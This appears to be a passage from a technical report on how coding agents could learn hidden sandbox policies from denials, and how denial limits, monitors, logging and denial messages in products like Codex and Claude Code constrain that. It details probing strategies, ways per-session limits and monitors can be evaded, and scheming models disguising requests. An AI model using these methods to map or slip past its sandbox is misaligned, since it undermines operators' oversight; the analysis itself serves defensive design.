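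Existing standards and products support this. *Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, specifies how the component that makes access decisions communicates with the component that enforces them. In one of its examples, a denial includes two reasons. The administrator's reason identifies the policy that the request failed, while the user's reason only reports insufficient privileges and recommends contacting the administrator. The enforcing component receives both, so it has to remove the administrator's reason before it passes the denial to an agent.

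Cerbos' *Debugging authorization decisions* describes a version of the company's authorization software that puts an identifier in every response but includes which policy applied only if the request asks for that information. If the operator has turned on decision logging, they can use the identifier to find the full record. An agent can report the identifier to its user, who can ask the operator to look it up.

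If a sandbox uses 404 to hide a resource, it should attach the same kind of number to every genuine 404. Otherwise the number would show that the resource exists.

A useful log entry has to include more than the rule. Shen and colleagues recommend recording who made the request, what operation they attempted and which resource they wanted. In the five server programs they examined, between 14% and 65% of the places where the code denied access logged nothing by default, and most existing messages didn't identify the requester. For a coding agent, the entry should also name the process that made the request. An operator could then tell whether the model kept trying to reach a blocked host or a package installer was retrying automatically. The records in Boundary-Bench couldn't show this difference.

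The extra detail takes up little space unless denials are common. When Shen and colleagues replayed real traffic to a web server that denied 0.6% of requests, the detailed messages made the error log 0.3% larger. When 13% of requests were denied, the log grew by 24% and the server ran about 5% slower.

The log must be somewhere the agent can't read it. Both Codex and Claude Code can read most files on the machine by default, so the agent could read a log on the same computer and learn all the reasons that its denial messages leave out. The operator should send the log to another system or explicitly block the agent from reading it.

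## Limiting denials and noticing probing

A log records denials but doesn't prevent them. To restrict how much an agent can learn, and not just how much each refusal explains, an administrator has to limit the number of answers it gets. A rate limit restricts the agent's requests to, for example, ten a minute. A denial limit stops the agent or calls a person after a set number of denials.

A rate limit slows the agent's learning but doesn't change how many requests it needs. At ten requests a minute, binary search finds a cutoff among a million values in two minutes, and trying 1,000 hosts to find the one that is open takes at most 100 minutes.

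The delay from a rate limit is useful if someone notices the probing before it finishes. At one request a minute, the host search can take almost 17 hours, so a search that starts at six in the evening may still be running when a person reads the log the next morning. A rate limit can also help if the administrator regularly changes the secret part of the policy before an agent could learn it.

### How much a denial limit caps

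A denial limit puts a ceiling on what the agent can learn, however long it keeps working. Suppose the agent may make *q* requests but has to stop at its *L*-th denial. It can then see at most

C(*q*, 0) + C(*q*, 1) + … + C(*q*, *L*)

different sequences of answers, where C(*q*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *q* requests fail. By the same counting argument as before, the agent can distinguish no more policies than that. For 1,000 requests and a limit of 20 denials, the ceiling is about 138 bits, compared with 1,000 bits without a limit. That puts the coin-toss policy far out of reach. In practice the agent would have to stop after about 40 requests, because half of them fail.

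A limit on denials works best when most requests fail. If one host in 1,000 is open and the agent must stop at its 20th denial, it has a 2% chance of finding the open host.

A limit on denials helps much less when permitted requests also carry information. In the earlier example, an agent needs 20 requests to learn a rule that requires three of 20 attributes, but the policy denies only three of those requests. Even with a limit of three denials in total, an agent could learn up to 27 bits over 1,000 requests, enough in principle to identify one policy among more than 100 million. A denial limit therefore works well for a short allowlist of unpredictable names but poorly for a simple rule.

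### The thresholds in Codex and Claude Code

Both products limit denials, but they count denials differently. Codex counts them within a turn, which is the work the agent does in response to one message from the user. According to OpenAI, Codex shows a warning and abandons the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count to zero.

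Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the consecutive count. Users and administrators can't change either limit.

A session can contain more than 20 blocks in total, because the counter lasts for the whole session but resets each time it triggers a pause. If a person lets the work continue four times, for example, the session can contain up to 100 blocks.

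Codex's ten-in-50 rule is closer to a rate limit than a cap on total denials, with the window measured in reviews instead of minutes. Old denials drop out of the window as new reviews arrive, so a very long turn can contain any number of denials if they are spread out enough.

Both products count the reviewer's decisions, so a fixed rule that refuses a connection or a write doesn't by itself change either count. Claude Code also doesn't count cases in which a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request. Under another rule, Claude Code can stop the turn if its server responds ten times in a row without a verdict.

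Unattended sessions need particular care because the denial limit may no longer stop them. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it said that a run with no user interface would end when it reached the limit. Anthropic now says that in a non-interactive run with no tool to answer permission prompts, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. An administrator who schedules such runs and wants a cap has to add one, for instance in the script that starts them.

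Anthropic describes its limit on denials as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. Trębacz and colleagues stop a run after repeated denials to make it less likely that Codex will game the reviewer. Both companies publish their general rules, so they evidently didn't design these limits to keep the rules secret.

### Why the unit counted matters

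A limit of 20 means little until the administrator knows what it is 20 per. Take a hypothetical company in which 100 people each start four agent sessions a day, with ten turns in each session and 25 tool calls in each turn. The same limit allows very different totals:

| Each counter covers | Most denials possible in a day |
|---|---|
| One turn | 80,000 |
| One session | 8,000 |
| One person's account | 2,000 |
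| The whole company | 20 |

These totals matter only if one session can use another's results. If each session starts with no memory of the others, an agent looking for the one open host among 1,000 has a 2% chance of finding it in each session. If agents keep notes in a shared project folder, 50 sessions together could try every host. An administrator should therefore choose the unit according to which sessions can share what they learn.

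If the limit of 20 denials applied to the whole company, legitimate work would reach it almost at once. The company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day. If the reviewer wrongly denies 0.4% of them, that makes 400 false denials a day, and the shared counter reaches 20 about 24 minutes into an eight-hour day. Raising the limit to 460 would prevent nearly all false alarms if the errors are independent, but 20 extra denials from one agent would then be hard to distinguish from the ordinary daily variation, which is also about 20.

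A narrow counter is better for stopping an agent, and a wide one for alerting a person. The wide counter is more useful if it groups denials by resource, because 20 denials spread over 20 projects are probably noise, while 20 denials for the same database in different sessions are worth investigating.

### What a limit costs honest work

The 0.4% in that example is the false-denial rate that Anthropic measured for an early version of its classifier. At that rate, 1,000 harmless tool calls produce about four false denials, and an agent needs about 5,000 harmless calls to reach 20:

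20 / 0.004 = 5,000.

A false denial usually does little harm by itself. Anthropic says the agent typically loses one retry and then finds another path, whereas ending the session after each one would be a serious problem for long tasks.

If false denials are independent, a session of 1,000 harmless calls has about a one in 100 million chance of reaching 20 denials. The chance is about 0.35% for 2,500 calls and slightly more than half for 5,000. The limit of three denials in a row would rarely interfere, because three independent errors would occur in a row only about once in 16 million calls.

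The figures depend heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a quick filter that leans toward blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. At that rate, 1,000 harmless calls would produce 85 false denials, and an agent would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 calls. The second stage makes the limit tolerable, but it raises the share of unauthorized actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

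The 0.4% is also somewhat uncertain. It represents about 40 errors in 10,000 calls, so by chance alone the true rate could be roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, which would change the 5,000 to between 4,000 and 6,700. The classifier has changed since that measurement, and Anthropic employees made all the calls in the sample.

#### When false denials cluster

The weakest assumption here is that blocks are independent of each other. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure. If its context doesn't show that a storage bucket belongs to the company, it may block several uploads to that bucket in a row.

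Suppose false denials still make up 0.4% of calls, but each has a 30% chance of being followed immediately by another. A run of false denials then starts about once in 360 calls, and 9% of those runs (0.3 × 0.3) reach three denials. An honest agent would hit the limit of three in a row about once every 4,000 calls instead of once in 16 million.

Clustering by session changes the effect of the other limit. If all the false denials fall in the 5% of sessions that use unfamiliar infrastructure, the rate in those sessions is 8%, and they reach the limit of 20 denials after about 250 calls. The remaining 95% never reach it. The average over all sessions is the same as before, but a few teams get all the false denials, and they are likely to conclude that the product doesn't work.

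Gusto's figure, a denial in roughly 10% of sessions, is weak evidence about which picture is more accurate. If each call independently had a 0.4% chance of a false denial, a third of 100-call sessions would contain at least one, and the share would be 10% only for sessions of about 26 calls. If Gusto's sessions usually run longer than that, either its rate per call is lower or its denials cluster. Vorwerck doesn't give session lengths, although one Gusto engineer describes working in bursts of twenty minutes.

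The remedy for this kind of cluster is to supply the missing context rather than raise the limit. An administrator can tell Claude Code's classifier which repositories, buckets and services the company trusts. OpenAI similarly advises fixing Codex's sandbox boundary when too many mundane actions need review, for example by adding a scratch folder that the agent may write to.

A limit that also counted refusals by fixed rules would interrupt honest work much more often. Most network denials in Boundary-Bench, for example, were repeats. Counting each blocked destination once would avoid penalizing an agent for retries it learns nothing from.

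### What extraction monitors look for

A denial limit applies equally to every agent, while a monitor is meant to identify the ones that are probing. Most research on detecting probing comes from work on model extraction.

An early and influential example is PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019. It exploited the way extraction methods of the time generated many artificial inputs, often by making small, systematic changes to earlier ones. For each new query, PRADA measured the distance to the nearest earlier query that had received the same label. Ordinary customers' distances roughly followed a bell curve, and PRADA raised an alarm when a customer's distances departed too far from that shape. In the researchers' tests, it detected every extraction method then known, with no false alarms.

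That result didn't last, because the shape of the queries came from those particular methods, not from extraction in general. Other researchers soon copied image classifiers with ordinary photographs instead of artificial images. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with PRADA, proposed a way to distinguish such photographs from honest queries, but found that a more realistic adversary could copy complex models despite the known defenses.

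A sandbox monitor can use comparable signs. An agent that tries 40 different blocked hosts in alphabetical order looks more like it is probing than one whose installer tries the same host 40 times. Other signs are requests unrelated to the task and a series of requests that each change one detail of the last. But an agent debugging a failed upload also changes one detail at a time. Honest agents search for working routes as part of their job, as they did in the statistics task, so monitoring agents is harder than monitoring image queries, as PRADA did.

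#### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether a better monitor could solve the problem permanently. An observational defense examines a client's queries to determine whether the client is copying the model. Ideally, it would let honest clients use the model freely and catch any client whose queries were enough to reconstruct it.

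Karchmer proves that no efficient defense can meet both requirements for models that a reasonably small decision tree can express, because a learner can make informative queries that no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

The theorem is relevant to sandboxes because many authorization policies are effectively decision trees. It shows that for any given monitor, some learner could escape detection. It doesn't show that coding agents behave like that learner, so a monitor can still be useful for catching careless probing. The theorem also doesn't affect a hard limit on denials, which doesn't try to distinguish honest agents from probing ones. Such a limit gives up the requirement that honest agents can continue freely, since it also restricts any honest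 agent that reaches it.

#### Evidence beyond the requests

Unlike the owner of a prediction service, an operator of agents knows what task the user set and can often read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

Neither Codex's reviewer nor Claude Code's classifier sees the agent's private reasoning. Anthropic regards reading the reasoning as a complement to reviewing actions. Rules on actions can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning, and the reasoning may reveal the purpose behind actions that look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection from a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could word its request to look benign, or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. They recommend other monitoring for that risk, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

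### Why most alarms will be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behavior it looks for is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, and one in 10,000 involves deliberate probing. The monitor catches 90% of the probing sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate probing | 10 | 9 |
| Everything else | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

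Nine of the roughly 1,009 alarms are real, which is less than 1%. Reviewing each alarm for ten minutes would take 168 hours a month, about one full-time job. A reviewer who finds nothing in the first hundred is unlikely to read the next hundred carefully.

Catching more of the probing sessions barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, but the rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% before half the alarms were real.

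A second check on the flagged sessions is more realistic. If it also catches 90% of probing and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about eight real alarms and ten false ones remain, which one person could review. The errors probably won't be fully independent, because a task that doesn't fit its policy can cause false alarms in both checks. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the user's instructions, rather than another count of the same denials.

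The low base rate of probing is also a reason not to let the first alarm stop an agent automatically. In this example, an automatic stop would interrupt about 111 honest sessions for each one with deliberate probing. Saving the record for later review would not disrupt those honest sessions. Probing might be more common in sessions that read untrusted web pages, so a company could reasonably act sooner on alarms from those.

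### Delays, wrong answers and calls to a person

When an agent accumulates denials, an administrator has milder options than ending its session. The sandbox could delay its answers, give some false ones or refer requests to a person. The table compares these measures for a search for one open host among 1,000, assuming a 0.4% false-denial rate and an average delay of 30 seconds.

| Measure | Effect on the search | Cost per 1,000 harmless calls |
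|---|---|---|
| Delay every request | Up to 8.3 hours longer | 8.3 hours |
| Delay only denials | Up to 8.3 hours longer | 2 minutes |
| Wrongly deny 10% of permitted requests | 10% chance that one pass over the hosts misses the open one | About 100 extra failures |
| Call a person after 20 denials | 2% chance of success before the call | One call in 5,000 calls |

Delaying only denials is clearly better than delaying every response, because an honest agent receives few denials. But this slows a binary search by at most ten minutes, so like any rate limit, it offers little protection for a simple rule. If the sandbox takes longer to apply some rules than others, the response time can reveal which rule refused a request. Random delays make these differences harder to detect. Returning every denial at the same fixed time after the request hides them completely, as long as that time exceeds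 the slowest check.

#### Deliberately wrong answers

The owner of a prediction service can distort a confidence score and leave the label correct, so most customers notice nothing. A sandbox that answers only yes or no has no minor detail to distort. Permitting a forbidden request would defeat the policy, so every deliberate error has to be a refusal of something the agent is allowed to do.

If the sandbox wrongly refuses each permitted request with probability *w*, independently each time, one answer can carry at most

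log₂(1 + (1 − *w*) *w*^(*w*/(1 − *w*)))

bits. For *w* = 10% that is 0.76 bits instead of one, so the minimum number of requests rises by about 31%. In return, one honest request in ten fails for no reason. This is a very bad trade. It also ruins the denial limit, since an honest agent would now reach 20 denials after about 200 permitted requests.

The sandbox could instead choose the false refusals once and repeat them consistently. Asking again would then reveal nothing, but the sandbox would always refuse those requests, however legitimate. In effect, the administrator would have added random rules to the policy. Users and agents may also learn from false refusals that a denial doesn't always reflect a real rule, which encourages them to retry.

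#### Calls to a person

A person, unlike a counter, can consider what the agent is trying to do, but people's attention fades. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked six that it had allowed.

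The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, so people may do better on their own systems. But among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain some of the gap.

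These results support asking a person for approval only rarely. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. A person who gets one request after 20 denials has had less chance to become numb to prompts than one who gets a request every few minutes. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so making requests rare isn't enough to ensure good review. The person also needs to see the pattern of denials, because 20 that all concern one storage bucket suggest a missing setting, while 20 that concern unrelated credentials suggest a more serious problem. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and Codex keeps up to ten recent denials per conversation.

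Frequent interruptions also lead users to remove the checks that cause them. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. An administrator can disable the mode for a whole organization, but people who can't avoid the prompts may approve them faster.

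Pausing to ask a person delays work most when nobody is there to answer. An engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished pieces of work after it had run until 5 a.m. If a cluster of false denials had paused that agent at 10:30, it would have waited all night. Claude Code sets a deadline in one such case. When an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, the user has two minutes to respond in the terminal before Claude Code refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three of these prompts expire unanswered, Claude Code refuses further attempts immediately, without asking, until the user sends a new message. The agent can continue with other work in the meantime.

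## A worked assessment of a coding agent's sandbox

Suppose a company adopts the strictest Boundary-Bench policy for its coding agents. This policy is convenient to assess because Davidovich and colleagues published all of it. It has an allowlist of 205 domains, read-only system folders and no administrator rights. The company's administrator wants to estimate how many requests an agent would need to learn these rules, and then has to decide which rules to publish, what denials should say, what limit to set and what to log.

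### What the agent sees

Denials reach the agent as ordinary error messages, most of which could have another cause:

| Blocked action | What the agent sees | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to an unlisted domain | "403" with no explanation | The remote site refused the request |
| Connecting without using the proxy | "Connection refused" | No program is listening at that address |
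| Writing to a protected folder | "Read-only file system" | The system has locked a damaged disk |
| Mounting a disk or changing the firewall | "Operation not permitted" | Ordinary ownership rules |
| Switching to the administrator account | The command fails | A wrong password |

The network denials are the most ambiguous, while the file and privilege errors at least suggest which kind of restriction the agent has met. The policy doesn't restrict reading files, so the agent learns nothing about the policy from a successful read unless the file describes the rules.

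### The network list for an agent that knows nothing

Assume first that the agent can name a million domains and knows that exactly 205 of them are open, but has no idea which. The number of possible lists is C(1,000,000, 205), and

log₂ C(1,000,000, 205) ≈ 2,800 bits.

The agent therefore needs at least about 2,800 yes-or-no answers in the worst case. If the names are unrelated and it has to test them one at a time, it may need 999,999. The second figure is so much larger because only about one name in 4,900 is open. Each answer therefore provides just 0.0028 bits on average, so collecting 2,800 bits takes a million requests.

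The agent may have to try nearly all of the 999,795 blocked names, which would take about 50,000 sessions if the administrator limited each session to 20 denials. Anthropic's limit of 20 in Claude Code doesn't count a proxy's 403s, so the administrator would need a separate counter.

The million is only an assumption, and changing it affects the results very unevenly:

| Domains the agent considers | Bits needed to specify the list | Requests in the worst case | Sessions at 20 denials each |
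|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 727 | 999 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1,437 | 9,999 | 490 |
| 100,000 | 2,121 | 99,999 | 4,990 |
| 1 million | 2,802 | 999,999 | 49,990 |
| 10 million | 3,483 | 9,999,999 | about 500,000 |

At the larger sizes, considering ten times as many domains adds about 680 bits but multiplies the requests and sessions by ten. Anyone who quotes the number of sessions should also say how many domains they assumed.

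For an agent doing ordinary work, the relevant number may be much smaller than any in the table. An agent that needed only the 30 domains in the benchmark's reference solutions, nine of which are open, could test them all in 30 requests. It would get 21 denials, so it would need two sessions instead of 50,000.

### What the agent already knows

Real agents know a lot about software development, and this list comes from the public default for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Its 205 entries include all 202 that were in Anthropic's default in July 2026. The other three belong to OpenRouter, which connected the benchmark's agents to their models.

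OpenAI's published list for Codex overlaps less, but 59 of its 71 entries appear word for word among the 205. An agent that expected exactly those 71 domains to be open would be wrong about 12 of them and would miss 146 others. Kiro also publishes a default list with many of the same names.

The next table shows how much each list would help. It is based on the same assumption of a million domains, and on the assumption that the agent knows how many names on its remembered list are open and how many other open names it has yet to find.

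| What the agent knows at the start | Entries it recognizes | Bits still missing | Requests in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of entries | 0 | 2,802 | 999,999 |
| OpenAI's default | 59 | about 2,110 | about 1 million |
| Anthropic's default | 202 | 57 | about 1 million |
| Anthropic's default and OpenRouter's domains | 205 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing Anthropic's default removes 98% of the uncertainty but hardly changes the worst case, because the three missing domains could be anywhere among the other 999,798. Having that many candidates gives the company almost no protection, because the agent already knows nearly every domain it could use, and the other three lead only to a model provider that may be listed in the agent's settings.

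The company would struggle to keep the allowlist secret even from an agent that didn't remember it, because the list includes code.claude.com, where Anthropic publishes the default.

A remembered list goes out of date. Ten of the default's categories had a total of 132 entries in July, and by November Anthropic had added eight entries and removed eight. An agent relying on the July version would notice a removed entry when a request failed, but it might never try the new ones. To check its memory to the 5% standard used earlier, it would need about sixty successful requests of the kind it normally makes.

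### The file and privilege rules

The file rules protect 12 system folders, including those that hold installed programs and system settings. They leave eight places writable, such as the working folders and the main temporary folder. If the agent assumed that each of these 20 places could be writable or protected independently of the others, it would need 20 requests to learn which were writable. Only 12 of those requests would fail, so a limit of 20 denials wouldn't interrupt it.

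Most agents would need fewer, because the rules follow a common convention. Claude Code and Codex also limit writes mostly to the working folder by default.

An agent can't predict every rule from the convention. Linux normally has a second temporary folder that any user can write to, but this policy makes it read-only, along with most of the agent's home folder. An agent that expects to write in either place will learn from its first failed attempt that it can't.

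The privilege rules are even simpler. Once the agent knows that it is an ordinary user and cannot regain administrator rights, it can predict most other privilege denials.

### Turning the estimates into decisions

#### Which rules to publish

The administrator should publish all three sets of rules, after checking that every entry on the allowlist would be acceptable even if the agent knew the whole list. The file and privilege rules are too easy to learn for secrecy to matter, and nearly all of the allowlist is already public.

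The check should start with the broadest entries. Fifteen of the 205 are wildcards, which allow access to every subdomain of a domain. One covers amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers store their own files. An entry without a wildcard can be broad too. Docker's *Policies*, which documents another sandbox for agents, warns that allowing github.com permits access to anything its users have uploaded. If the company can't accept that much access, it should narrow or remove the entry.

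If a private host's name reveals something sensitive, it is usually better to give the host a meaningless name and list it individually than to use a wildcard for the company's internal domain. A wildcard would keep the name off the list, but it would also open every other host in that domain.

Publishing the rules adds very little overhead to ordinary work. The allowlist takes up a few thousand characters of the agent's instructions, and somebody has to update that copy whenever the policy changes.

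#### What denials should say

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. It recommends that every refusal name its source, such as a person, a rule or a safety check, and state that the action didn't happen. For hard rules, it would also forbid workarounds.

That last instruction needs careful wording under this policy. Agents often have to find the same software somewhere else, which is a perfectly good solution. Davidovich and colleagues found that the network rules alone made only one task impossible. For everything else that the reference solutions downloaded from blocked domains, a permitted domain offered an equivalent. A network denial could therefore say:

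> The sandbox did not send this request because example.org is not on the allowlist. Retrying will not help. Use a source on the allowlist or ask the user.

The GitHub proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions refuses requests to GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, the other being REST. According to Anthropic, the 403 response explains that GraphQL is blocked and gives the REST command to use instead.

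A longer message uses a few more tokens but could prevent many repeat requests. It won't stop a package installer's automatic retries, and an installer may show the model only the status code 403. In that case, the harness has to add the explanation. The file and privilege errors can stay as they are, since they didn't lead to repeats in the benchmark.

#### Which limit to set

A denial limit can help the company spot an agent that is stuck or keeps trying blocked actions, though the company doesn't need one to protect a list it has published. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* leaves open how many denials to allow, so the administrator should measure how many occur in ordinary work before setting the limit.

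Repeated denials for the same destination can greatly inflate the count, and one Boundary-Bench trial recorded 171 network denials. The counter should therefore include each blocked destination only once per session and alert a person when it reaches 20, without stopping the agent. The only burden on ordinary work is the time someone spends on alerts.

The administrator can then check whether false alarms are rare enough for the alert to stop sessions automatically. If it doesn't go off in any of 299 ordinary sessions, they can be 95% confident that it would interrupt fewer than 1% of similar sessions, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

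#### What to log

Each log entry for a network request should also record the session and whether any 403 came from the proxy or the remote site. Docker's sandbox, for example, lists blocked requests by sandbox, host and rule. Coder's *Agent Firewall*, a network filter for coding agents, sends its logs to a central system so an administrator can compare sessions.

The log should also include successful requests. For an agent choosing blindly among a million domains, one success gives about 12 bits of information and one denial about 0.0003, so a log of denials alone would omit almost everything the agent had learned. Logging takes storage and someone's time, but it doesn't interrupt the agent.

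#### The cost of the restrictions themselves

These four measures have much smaller drawbacks than the restrictions, which lowered the success rate on solvable Boundary-Bench tasks by 7.4 percentage points. The company also has to maintain the restrictions. Anthropic calls sandboxing high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring, and OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take some trial and error.

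The administrator can find many of the problems before any agent runs by replaying working solutions to the company's usual tasks under the new policy. In Boundary-Bench, most of the additional failures later occurred on tasks identified by this test. The company could then add a missing domain, install software in advance or give those tasks a different sandbox.

### Errors that spoil the estimate

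#### Using the wrong policy class

The calculation treated the allowlist as 205 separate names, which understates what the agent can reach. Each wildcard can cover any number of hosts, and some products have routes that bypass the allowlist. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, Anthropic handles GitHub operations and connections to outside tools separately. Sessions can also reach most hosts for which a user has stored a key, whether or not the allowlist includes them.

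This error shows up in the log as a successful connection to a host that the estimate treats as closed. If a host is open at one point in a session and closed at another, the policy may have changed. Changes to the network settings in Claude Code's cloud reach existing sessions within about a minute.

#### Reading the worst case as typical

An agent can find one open domain much sooner than the 50,000 sessions it would need to learn the entire list. Even a blind search finds its first open domain after about 4,900 requests on average, and an agent that starts with a well-known package registry will probably find one immediately.

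An agent choosing blindly among a million domains has only a 2% chance of any success in its first 100 requests. If the log shows that an agent succeeded within its first few requests, the administrator should discard the estimate based on the agent knowing nothing.

#### Ignoring what sessions share

A limit per session doesn't cap what agents learn in total if sessions share their results. A company with 400 sessions a day would complete 50,000 in 125 days without any of them exceeding the limit.

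Agents can share results without anyone planning it. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviewer's sessions on the user's machine by default, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyze them before changing the policy. A later session could therefore learn from earlier denials. Each Claude Code cloud session starts on a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the project. This leaves fewer ways to pass on notes, but an agent can still save them in the project.

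To detect sharing, the administrator can compare the blocked destinations in sessions that do similar work. Agents that don't know each other's results tend to try the same blocked hosts, as they did in Boundary-Bench's statistics task. If agents in later sessions stop trying hosts that were blocked in earlier ones, they are probably getting the information from somewhere. The administrator should expect this after publishing the list.
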